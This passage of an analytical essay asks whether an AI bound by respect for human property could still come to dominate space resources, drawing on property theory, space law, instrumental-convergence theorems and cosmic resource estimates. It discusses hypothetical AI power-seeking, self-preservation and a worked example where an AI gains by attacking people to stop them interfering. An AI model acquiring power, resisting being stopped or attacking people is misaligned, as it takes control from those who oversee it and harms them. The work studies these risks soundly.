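Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people fully own themselves but deny that whoever finds something first may keep it. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* (2005), hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense. They define these as things with no moral standing that no agent, except possibly a god, has altered, so an untouched asteroid clearly qualifies. On this view, the AI doesn't gain full title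 to the asteroid by arriving first, even if it makes people richer in other ways.

Which of the AI's acts are wrong depends on the kind of equality. If everyone may use natural resources but nobody may appropriate them, the AI can mine freely but does wrong if it claims the belt as its own and keeps others out. If all people own the belt jointly, the AI may do wrong by starting to mine without a majority's approval.

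Steiner has defended something like a third arrangement, in which anyone may take a resource without asking but must pay everyone an equal share of its full competitive value. If rights to the AI's part of the belt would sell for eight quadrillion dollars, each of eight billion people would receive a million. But if an AI arrived before anyone else could reach the belt, it might pay almost nothing. Others would have little reason to bid unless they were willing to pay now for what the asteroids would be worth later.

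Otsuka's version avoids this problem by allowing a taker to keep only as much as leaves everyone with an equally valuable opportunity for a good life. People would probably have a strong complaint if the AI's asteroids could have greatly improved their lives. Whether the AI has a competing claim depends on whether its own life can go well or badly.

Fried's *Left-Libertarianism* (2004) describes left-libertarians as seeking a compromise between libertarians and egalitarians, and as reaching equal shares through Locke's condition that enough be left for others. Vallentyne and colleagues reply that not all left-libertarians derive equality from their libertarian commitments, and that self-ownership is compatible with very unequal ownership of the world. They defend equal claims as a separate principle. A boundary constraint that protects only bodies and minds therefore gives nobody a share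 of the asteroids, and a designer who wanted people to have one would have to add that entitlement.

### People not yet born

Hardly anyone alive today would miss the asteroid belt, so whether taking it wrongs anyone depends largely on whether "others" includes people born later. Locke tested his rule against a later, more crowded world than Adam's and thought it still held because there was enough land for twice as many people. Nozick's argument about the last asteroid also depends on latecomers having a complaint, and a latecomer like Zoe might be born three hundred years after the AI arrives.

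Giving Zoe a complaint on Nozick's own terms faces two difficulties. First, his condition protects people who are "no longer at liberty" to use a thing, and someone who didn't exist when it was taken never had that liberty. Second, the arrival of a powerful AI would change where people lived and whom they had children with. After a few generations, most of the people alive would never have been born if the AI had left the belt alone. If Zoe is one of them, she cannot say that she would have been better off without the taking, because she would not have existed.

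An equal-share theory doesn't need that comparison, since Zoe could have a claim to a share simply because she is a person. But including her shrinks everyone's share. If a thousand people will be born for each person alive today, the AI would owe most of its payment to people who don't exist yet, perhaps through a trust. Human mining companies would owe them the same, so nobody could use this principle to stop the AI and then divide the belt only among the living.

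### The constraint needs a theory of property

If everyone has an equal claim to the belt, an AI that takes 99.9% of it without asking or paying crosses a boundary, just as it would by taking a little money from each of eight billion bank accounts. A constraint that included this theory of property would forbid the taking, or at least require payment for it, and premise 1 would fail. Under Nozick's theory, the AI could probably proceed after paying modest compensation, and under Narveson's it could proceed without paying.

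Whether an AI can reach dominance in space without violating boundaries therefore depends partly on which theory of property its designers write into the constraint. They can't avoid the choice by leaving property out, because the constraint would then protect only people's bodies.

Calling something "unowned" may already involve a choice about which relationships to it count. In *Engineering Territory*, the political theorist Alina Utrata (2023) argues that European colonists turned land into territorial property in the process of taking it from peoples who had related to it differently, and that calling space an empty frontier relies on the same way of thinking. Locke's examples include the "vacant places of America", although people already lived on that continent. Taking the asteroid belt would displace no one, because nobody lives there, but Utrata's point would still apply to the Moon,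 which some communities regard as an ancestor and which everyone uses as a light.

Designers who wanted to avoid philosophy might tell the AI to follow existing law.

### What the law permits

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not settle whether taking unowned space resources wrongs anyone. Article I lets all states explore and use space, guarantees them free access to every area of celestial bodies, and requires that this use benefit all countries. Article II forbids national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It is disputed whether Article II also covers private companies and ore that has been mined.

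Utrata interprets the treaty as making space a commons. If she is right, Locke's theory may forbid taking space resources that it would otherwise allow people to take, because he thought nobody could enclose land held in common by agreement unless all the other commoners consented. He was thinking of English commons, which belonged to a parish or a country rather than to mankind, but a treaty among more than a hundred states is also an agreement.

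A 2015 US statute gives American citizens and companies property rights in resources they extract from space. An AI would need such a citizen or company to hold those rights on its behalf. The statute does not give miners the asteroid or ground they extract from. This limit matters more on the Moon, where the ground around a mine stays open to others, than on an asteroid, which an AI could take entirely by extracting all the rock. The statute also makes these rights subject to America's international obligations, so the dispute about Article II affects them too.

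Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to set stricter rules for natural resources, but the largest space powers did not join. Signatories to the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, affirm, in line with the American position, that extracting resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation.

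A United Nations working group has been trying to find common ground since 2022, when it began a five-year mandate, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024). By October 2025 its draft principles included a possible clause with nearly the same wording as the Accords, but Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this among the proposals on which members had not reached a common understanding. The United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026) reports that in 2026 the group agreed to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, hold the first of up to six further meetings on 24 September, and aim for consensus by 2027. Even if the group reaches consensus, the principles might not be binding, because the draft preamble from COPUOS, the UN committee to which the group belongs, includes bracketed text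 stating that they create no legally binding rights or obligations.

Some writers on space governance claim that it is currently legal to seize power by building a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. They argue that every step has a precedent. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought pieces of asteroids back to Earth, and few people objected to the agencies keeping them. American law lets companies sell what they mine in space. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun and runs on sunlight.

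These precedents are real but very small. Hayabusa2 returned about five grams of rock, and the Parker probe leaves practically all the Sun's light for everyone else. A swarm that filled every good orbit would look much more like the appropriation "by use or occupation" that Article II forbids to nations, and it would be hard to reconcile with the free access that Article I guarantees. The American statute does not mention sunlight. A private builder could answer that Article II applies only to nations, though states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. No court has ruled on these questions, so the swarm's legality is untested. An AI told to follow existing law would have to decide what Article II means, unless its designers had specified this.

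## Why an AI held to human boundaries might still seek resources

An AI that is free to take an asteroid would still need a reason to want one, and some tasks, such as answering letters for an insurance company, have no obvious use for an asteroid's metal. The usual reason for expecting an AI to want resources anyway goes back to Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to acquire resources and use them efficiently, even if its goal looked harmless. It would also try to improve itself, protect itself and keep its goals from changing. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. A boundary constraint stops an AI from taking resources from people, but it doesn't counteract other ways of acquiring them.

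The best-known version of this idea, the instrumental convergence behind premise 3, comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an AI could be brilliant and want only paperclips. But he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same means, because those means would be useful for most goals. Matter and energy are obvious candidates, since an AI can turn them into computers, spacecraft or laboratories.

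Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would interfere with much else that they want. An AI might likewise mine asteroids because doing so would serve its other goals, without having any urge to mine them.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action in each region. It also has a pool of resources to share out among the regions, and its actions may need resources, use them up or produce more. Its utility is a sum over regions,

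U(s) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes U highest. What it does in one region affects another only through its resources, as when ore from one place becomes a factory somewhere else.

An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there. Take an AI that cares only about how many digits of π a computer in Nevada has calculated. It is indifferent to the asteroid belt, so one might expect it to leave the belt alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it won't, if three conditions hold:

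1. Some course of action in the belt pays for itself, as solar panels do when they collect more energy than it took to make them.
2. The agent can start on it without diverting resources that its plans elsewhere need.
3. With the belt's resources, the agent could achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them.

Every optimal plan then takes resources from the belt. For any plan that takes nothing from the belt, there is another that mines it and uses the resources for the computer. The belt adds the same amount to U under both plans, because the agent doesn't care what happens there. The mining plan does better in Nevada, so the first plan is not optimal.

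The result also covers an agent that cares about a region to a limited degree. Let Δᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region i. If the region's resources would add more than Δᵢ elsewhere, every optimal plan still involves taking them. An AI that valued an untouched Moon at 5 points would mine it for ore worth 8 points elsewhere. The model can also include space travel by assuming that the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has gathered and used the resources needed to get there. Reaching the region then becomes a convergent goal as well.

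Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not model a boundary constraint, but adding one only requires deleting every action that would change the human region without people's consent. The proof about the belt still works if the agent can mine and use the ore without changing the human region, because the two plans in the proof differ only in the belt and in what the agent uses the ore for.

They also build a toy version called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (burnt). Burning a bit permanently turns it into X and gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can spend to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but it may give some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and at least m bits elsewhere start at 0, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it gives the region some weight,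 it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s. People living in the region would probably dislike either result. A boundary constraint would protect their region, but the agent would go on burning other regions it doesn't care about as long as it had 0s left to change.

The proofs are easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. They also acknowledge several limits. The agent is a perfect maximiser that knows more or less everything relevant. It stands outside the universe it acts on, and other agents appear only as things whose behaviour it can predict. The sharp division into regions is also artificial. A Dyson swarm in the model could not shade the Earth, because only the agent's resources pass between regions. The model therefore doesn't cover cases like dimming the Sun,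 where work in space changes conditions on Earth.

### One unit owned and ninety-nine unowned

Suppose humans own 1 unit of resources, nobody owns the other 99, and an AI's success is proportional to the number of units it controls. If taking units uses up no resources, an AI that ignores boundaries ends up with 100 units and an AI that respects them ends up with 99. The constraint matters even less if additional resources bring diminishing returns. An AI whose success grows with the square root of its resources would score 10 without the constraint and about 9.95 with it.

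However, people may matter to the AI more as a threat than as a source of material. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they would stop the AI's expansion and leave it with nothing. Attacking them first would remove that chance, but the AI would lose 0.1 units.

| Plan | Expected units | Permitted under the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | Yes |
| Expand and leave people alone | 89.1 | Yes |
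| Attack people, then expand | 99.9 | No |

Without the constraint, the AI gains 10.8 units more by attacking than by expanding peacefully. Taking what people own adds only 1 unit, removing the risk that they will interfere adds 9.9, and the attack itself subtracts 0.1. With the constraint, the AI can't attack, so its best remaining plan is to expand peacefully, which is still 89.1 units better than staying at home.

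The constraint does affect how the AI would expand. Since it can't remove the 10% risk by force, it has a reason to reduce the risk by permitted means, such as lobbying governments, moving quickly, or starting with places that people can't reach. It would also have more reason to trade. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would. An AI that may not use force can get launches, land and electricity only by paying for them.

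If attacking used up 15 units instead of 0.1, even an AI with no constraint would leave people alone, because it would end up with 89.1 units rather than the 85 it would have after attacking. The constraint would then not change what the AI did. It matters most when attacking people would take few resources but they could still get in the AI's way.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alex Turner and colleagues proved the best-known formal results on this subject in 2021. They consider an agent that moves endlessly through a finite set of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. Roughly, they proved that in environments with certain kinds of symmetry, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open.

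Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order, the highest reward is behind the first door in a quarter of the arrangements. In the other three quarters, the best policy is to take the second door. If the first door stands for being switched off and the second for staying on, then staying on is optimal under most reward functions. The same is true of acquiring an industry in space if the first door stands for staying on Earth.

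These theorems are about optimal policies, and training doesn't reliably produce one. A system can also learn to earn rewards in training without making reward its goal, so a proof about reward functions may be of little use in predicting the trained system's goals. Developers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling them. If they mostly choose ones that favour the first door, it doesn't matter that most possible functions don't. Thorstad examines several theorems in this literature in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. According to Tarsney's summary in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Thorstad concludes that they don't strongly support worries about a catastrophe caused by AI.

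### Is wanting resources really the default?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that resource acquisition is a convergent goal at all. He argues that Bostrom's claim that agents will probably pursue certain things doesn't follow from the claim that those things would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An AI would likewise have to weigh an asteroid against the drawbacks of getting it. Gallow argues that we can't call those drawbacks small for a superintelligence without assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want.

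He then supposes that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He proves that in a single decision between two options, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to mine an asteroid and the other is to do nothing. The sampled desires can be about anything that happens in the world, including the AI's own actions, so a desire for worlds in which it mines is no more likely than a desire for worlds in which it doesn't.

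Gallow does find some biases in an AI that faces a series of decisions. It leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. But he denies that the last bias amounts to seeking survival or resources. Suppose an AI can choose either a safe option, which ends the game, or Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an AI with random desires will probably play, all else being equal.

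One reply is that ore is valuable because of what one can do with it later, which Gallow's result about single decisions leaves out. His results about series of decisions are therefore the relevant ones, and they show a bias towards having more choices. He accepts that this bias may overlap with seeking resources in particular cases. Whether asteroid mining is such a case depends on what else the AI could do with its time.

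Another reply is that Gallow's random desires may differ from the goals AIs will have. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy as one that would probably serve most goals that can be described compactly. "Make as many diamonds as possible" is a compact goal, and it gives the AI no reason to care where the carbon comes from. Gallow's random desires assign a separate value to every way the world could go, and writing one down would usually take an enormous amount of space. If training tends to produce compact goals, his sample is a poor guide to the AIs that people will build. But "do what the user asks and then stop" is also compact, so this reply doesn't settle how common ambitious goals will be.

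Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence against both Gallow and Thorstad. He describes an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. Suppose that, using only what it has on Earth, an AI can make any one of three outcomes 60% likely but can't reduce any of them below 20%. With an industry in the asteroid belt, it could make any one of them 90% likely and reduce the others to 5% each. If it wants one particular outcome, its best chance rises from 60% to 90%. If it wants to avoid one, its best chance rises from 80% to 95%. The belt widens its range for all three outcomes, and Tarsney proves that in such a case an agent with random goals will, with probability 1, choose the wider range. He thinks money, energy and computing power work roughly like this, although he admits that the comparison idealises them.

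Most real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can predict how agents will choose in all of them. Suppose an AI is offered either a shield or a factory, and there are three possible outcomes. The shield lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two at 50% each. The factory lets it make any one outcome 60% likely and leaves the others at 20% each. An AI that wants to avoid one outcome and is content with the other two should take the shield, which makes it 100% safe instead of 80%. An AI that wants only one of the three should take the factory, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. We can't tell which the AI will pick without knowing something about its goals.

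Tarsney argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. Even then, an agent may hold back if its prospects are already good or if seeking power would require it to give up a lot. He expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world of many strong rivals.

Asteroids fit the favourable case better than a coup does. An AI that tries to overthrow a government risks destruction and gives up the chance of peaceful trade. An AI that sends a few machines into space can still do almost everything on Earth that it could do before. But a few machines don't give it anything close to absolute power, so they would tempt it mainly if it expected them to multiply and was willing to wait.

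### Goals that might keep an AI at home

Bostrom explains how an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might still seek unlimited resources, even though the task seems to need only a few metres of wire. After making the clips, the AI can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It could build instruments to check, and then more instruments to check again. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep testing if it had nothing better to do and the tests used up nothing it cared about.

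Even a tiny penalty for taking resources would change this. If the AI is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, building more instruments could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. It would therefore leave an asteroid alone if touching it carried a penalty equivalent to a two-in-a-million drop in that chance. This makes an AI with a limited goal much easier to restrain than one that always benefits from more resources, provided that someone includes the penalty.

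Designers could also build an AI that accepts any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not sure that this would be safe, because building a second, more ambitious AI would be a reliable way to pass the threshold. The threshold allows that plan but doesn't favour it over a modest one.

Confining an AI's goal to one place does little to stop it from seeking resources elsewhere. An AI that cares only about the punctuality of trains in Osaka is indifferent to the asteroid belt, and in the regions model an indifferent agent will mine the belt if the ore would help the trains at all. A deadline works better. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Time spent hoarding resources would delay the milk. Likewise, an AI whose goal expires in two years has no use for a mine that takes twenty years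 to return the resources put into it.

Steep discounting, which means giving much less weight to the future than to the present, works partly like a deadline. Suppose an AI will wait a year for resources only if it gets 10% more of them. A mine that takes fifty years to produce a return would then have to yield about 117 times the resources used to build it. A probe that took a thousand years would have to yield more than 10⁴¹ times the resources used, so an AI this impatient would probably never leave the solar system. A less impatient AI could keep expanding even though resources in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it now. Bostrom points out that the resources needed to obtain them would also be spent in the distant future, so the AI discounts those as well. Discounting limits how long each step of an expansion can take to produce a return, but it does not limit the number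 of steps. If machines in space could recoup the resources used to build them within a few years, even an impatient AI might keep building them indefinitely.

An AI might also dislike side effects, meaning changes to the world that its task doesn't require. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the related example of an AI that would limit its own growth because its goal is to use as few resources as possible. To keep an AI out of the asteroid belt, an aversion to side effects would have to outweigh everything the AI could gain elsewhere by using the belt's resources. It would also have to count changes to a lifeless rock as side effects. A boundary constraint doesn't cover such changes, so a designer would have to add the aversion separately.

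Tarsney considers AIs with a direct aversion to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than a direct attraction to power. AIs might then still lean towards power on balance, but this would no longer be certain. But designers do know something about their own AIs and can train this aversion into them. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Steven Byrnes thinks that an AI could be good enough at pursuing distant goals to invent new technology and still have stable preferences about following norms, and he gives humans as an example.

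An AI that acts only when asked would have no plans of its own for the asteroid belt. But like the boxed AI that was asked for solar collectors, it could still serve a user who had such plans.

### What trained systems can show

Tarsney observes that language models are not very agent-like on their own, but that developers can embed them in systems that take an objective from a user, make a plan and carry it out. A person types the objective, so it is far from random. Tarsney cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such agents are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The distinction is less sharp now that developers also use reinforcement learning on language models.

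Tests of such agents usually cover tasks that take hours or days. If an agent rented more servers than its task required, that would be some evidence of a tendency to acquire things. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent would seek asteroids, because it can use the servers right away. The evidence would be stronger if an agent gathered resources it had no present use for, did so under many unrelated goals, and gave up short-term success to do it. The failures in BARC-Bench, in which agents missed unstated limits, don't show this pattern, because an agent can misjudge a limit without wanting anything for itself.

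Finding no such behaviour wouldn't prove much either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that a system which roughly maximises utility would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. An agent that can't plan a mine in space won't try to build one, whatever its goals. Tests on less capable agents would be more informative if the agents had small, easy opportunities to accumulate resources, so that lack of ability didn't hold them back.

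### If only a few AIs expand

Premise 3 might hold even if most AIs don't want more resources. Suppose a hundred AIs have one unit of resources each, and ninety-nine of them are content with that. The last one keeps using its resources to double its holdings. After ten doublings it has 1,024 units, or about 91% of the total. Most of the property in the solar system would then belong to one ambitious AI, even though 99% of AIs wanted no more than they started with.

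Byrnes describes a related kind of selection, between an AI that cares only about the distant future and one that also cares about following norms. Other things being equal, he expects the distant future to look more like what the first AI wants, because that AI can follow norms while this helps its reputation and break them when it can get away with it. A working boundary constraint would remove this advantage. It would not stop the hundredth AI from outgrowing the others, since that AI can double its holdings without breaking any norm.

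This route to dominance requires at least one ambitious AI, and the chance of that depends on how many AIs are trained separately. If each has a 1% chance of wanting to expand, the chance that at least one of two hundred does is 87%. If three companies train one AI each and run millions of copies of it, the chance is only about 3%, because copies of an AI want the same things it does. The argument is therefore much weaker in a world with few developers, although the chance would be higher if people gave AIs ambitious instructions.

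The ambitious AI must also get its machines off Earth, which people may be able to prevent, and there must be unowned resources left for it to take. Its copies and successors must keep wanting to expand. Gallow's results give some support to this last condition, since he considers preserving one's desires the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals.

Finally, it can succeed only if the ninety-nine modest AIs don't stop it. If their constraint protects other AIs' property, they are not allowed to dismantle its mines. They could reach the asteroids first, but then they would be expanding too. An AI with no use for asteroids might do this to keep a rival from taking them, especially if it was looking after people who might want them later. The modest AIs could avoid such a race if everyone agreed in advance on how much each AI may take, and if they could enforce that limit without violating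 the constraint.

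## How much matter and energy can be reached

An AI that keeps doubling its holdings needs more and more matter and energy, and on Earth it would soon run into other people's property. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much matter and energy lies beyond Earth. He puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. Estimates that count all the energy in the fuel people burn are closer to 20 trillion, but the difference is small compared with the steps in the table.

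| Source of power | Watts | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 times |
| The Sun's total output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion times |
| All the stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 100 billion times |
| All the galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 billion times |

The Sun puts out tens of trillions of times as much power as humanity uses.

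The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, according to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), but it gives off only as much light as 100 billion Suns because most stars are dimmer than ours. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, but together they give off only as much light as a billion Milky Ways because the Milky Way is unusually large.

### Asteroids, Mercury and the Sun itself

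An AI needs material to build sunlight collectors. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, 3% of the Moon's. Mercury has about 140 times as much, 3.3 × 10²³ kg, and Armstrong and Sandberg choose it as the raw material for their Dyson swarm. They suppose that half of Mercury could become mirrors orbiting at Mercury's present distance from the Sun. Spread evenly over a sphere of that radius, the mirrors would weigh 3.9 kg per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. This is far more than the swarm needs, since Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts.

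By the same arithmetic, half of the asteroid belt would make a film nearly four thousandths of a millimetre thick. An AI might therefore catch most of the Sun's light without touching a planet, although it would have to move the material far inwards, and much of it is rock rather than metal. Protecting the planets would not be enough to stop an AI from building a swarm.

The Sun has about six million times the mass of Mercury. In *On Eating the Sun*, Jessica Taylor argues that this mass is the most valuable resource nearby, since it makes up the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. She relies on physicist Seth Lloyd's result that the number of calculations a computer can do per second is at most proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass (E = mc²). A computer that could run its steps backwards would not have to use up this energy. The Sun might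 then be worth more as material for computers than as a source of light.

Even an AI that only wanted energy would have a reason to look beyond sunlight. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole through the surrounding disc of gas gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much, though nobody knows how to build a power station that works this way.

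Taylor expects machines to convert at least half of the Sun's mass within 10,000 years. A single coordinated power would want the computers so it could develop technology quickly, and competing rivals would each want more machines than the others. She infers from the general course of technological progress that the engineering is possible, but doesn't describe how to do it. An AI that had to keep Earth habitable would also have to replace the small share of sunlight that Earth receives.

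### Why the reachable universe is finite

On the largest scale, the expansion of space limits how far an AI could go. Cosmologists describe this expansion with the *scale factor*, a(t), which compares distances at time t with the same distances today. It equals 1 now, and when it reaches 2, widely separated galaxies will be twice as far apart as today. Dividing the actual distance between two such galaxies by a(t) gives their *comoving distance*, which stays nearly constant as space expands. Galaxies themselves do not grow, because gravity holds them together.

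In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, where c is the speed of light. Measured in comoving distance, this is c dt/a(t), so light makes less and less progress past the galaxies as space stretches. Adding up its progress from today into the endless future gives the limit

χ = c ∫ dt/a(t), from today to infinity

Ord calculates that light leaving Earth now will never reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away.

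An endless journey covers only a finite comoving distance because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In the standard model of cosmology (ΛCDM), the cause is *dark energy*, an unknown form of energy whose density stays constant as space grows. In the long run, distances double every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, light would cover a comoving distance of about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, and half as far in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years. The real limit is slightly smaller because space is now expanding faster, in proportion to its size, than it will later.

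The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. We can see so far because the light from the most distant regions set out soon after the Big Bang, when those regions were much closer to us. The observable universe has about 22 times the volume of the region that light leaving now can reach, so we could affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach.

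Ord calls everything within 16.5 billion light years the *affectable universe*. It contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and loses about three galaxies a year. It includes some galaxies that are moving away from us faster than light. Light from Earth can still reach them because the expansion of space also carries the light away from us, so its distance from Earth can also grow faster than the speed of light.

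Probes travel more slowly than light, so the reachable universe must be somewhat smaller than this. An AI that wanted to hear back from its probes would be limited to half the radius, about 8.2 billion light years, which contains only about 2 billion galaxies. A probe could go further, but messages it sent from there would never get home. An AI that wanted all the reachable galaxies would have to settle most of them with machines it could never contact again, and rely on those machines to keep its goals.

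### How many galaxies probes could reach

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes would travel if they coasted after launch. The last column shows what the count would be if it fell only with the cube of the speed.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Count by the cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 4.13 billion |
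| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 2.18 billion |
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 532 million |

If a probe keeps a constant speed, the volume it can reach is proportional to the cube of that speed. At half the speed of light, it gets half as far as light does, so it can reach an eighth of the volume.

A coasting probe slows down as space expands, because its momentum is inversely proportional to the scale factor. When distances have doubled, its momentum has halved, so a probe launched at 50% of light speed is moving at only 28%. One launched at 99% is still moving at 96%, because near the speed of light a large loss of momentum reduces the speed very little. Slower probes lose a larger share of their speed, so the number of galaxies a probe can reach falls faster than the cube of its launch speed.

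Ord suggests that a probe could stay near its top speed by running its engines continuously, or by stopping at galaxies along the way and accelerating again. The number of galaxies within reach would then closely follow the cube rule. His total of 20 billion is higher than the figures in the table partly because he assumes light speed and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. Ord's figures imply about 2.4 times as many galaxies in the same volume. At that density, a probe launched at 99% of light speed could reach almost ten billion galaxies.

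### Launching the probes and stopping them

Each probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's design carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build solar collectors, new probes, and copies of itself. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

A Dyson swarm powers magnetic guns or lasers that push the probes up to speed, so the probes carry fuel only for braking. This saves mass because a rocket has to carry extra fuel to move its own fuel. To stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, a nuclear fission rocket must weigh about 31 tonnes before it starts braking. If the probe also used such a rocket to reach that speed, it would weigh about 32 million tonnes at launch. For 80% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg choose fusion rockets of about 14 tonnes. For 99%, they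 choose antimatter rockets of only about 3 kg, because antimatter releases so much energy.

Most probes would fly straight to their target galaxies instead of hopping from star to star. With a swarm that turned a third of the Sun's light into useful power, launching probes to every galaxy in the table would take at most six hours.

Nobody has built any of this, and the six-hour launch time depends heavily on the size of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a 1980 design. With a replicator that size, the launches would take up to 11,400 years. That is still short next to the billions of years the probes spend travelling, but it would give people far longer to notice and object.

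Fuel efficiency matters even more. If the fission rocket were half as efficient as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, its mass would rise from 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000. Dust could also defeat the plan. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of little more than a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. They calculate that about 31 unshielded probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and they allow 40. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to more than 700 trillion per galaxy. Shielding might solve this problem, but they leave it out of their calculation.

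Even if no probe could cross between galaxies, an AI could still gain power over humanity, because the solar system's resources might be enough. It could also still take most of the cosmic endowment, which would shrink to the Milky Way because humans could not reach other galaxies either.

### From stars to lives and computations

Bostrom estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. He thinks these stars could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or about 10⁵⁸ lives of digital minds (people who exist as software).

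One can reproduce the biological figure with round numbers. Suppose that a tenth of 10²⁰ stars have a world that people can make habitable, that each world holds a billion people for a billion years, and that everyone lives for a century. Then there are

10¹⁹ worlds × 10⁹ people × 10⁷ lifetimes = 10³⁵ lives

For the digital figure, suppose that each star provides 10²⁶ watts for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years, and that computers perform 10²¹ operations with each joule of energy. The 10²⁰ stars then provide enough energy for 10⁸⁵ operations. If simulating one human life takes 10²⁷ operations, this is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives.

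These totals depend much less on the number of stars than on whether the people counted are biological or digital. Bostrom's highest star count is 100 times his lowest, whereas replacing biological people with digital ones multiplies the number of lives by 10²³. That larger factor assumes computers that work roughly at the thermodynamic limit, and it depends on a guess about how much computation a human mind needs. Someone who doubts that software can be conscious has no reason to count digital lives.

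Computers might also do far more with the same energy if they waited for the universe to cool. The minimum energy to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, which falls as the universe expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation. One galaxy that waited until then might do as much computing as a billion galaxies that had to send their results to a central point before the expansion of space cut them off. If this worked, an AI confined to the Milky Way could still do a huge amount of computing. But other researchers have questioned the strategy, and hardware might not work reliably at such low temperatures.

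### Other civilisations

All these estimates assume that nobody else has already taken the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if humans could build intergalactic probes, so could others. Even at half the speed of light, probes from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago.

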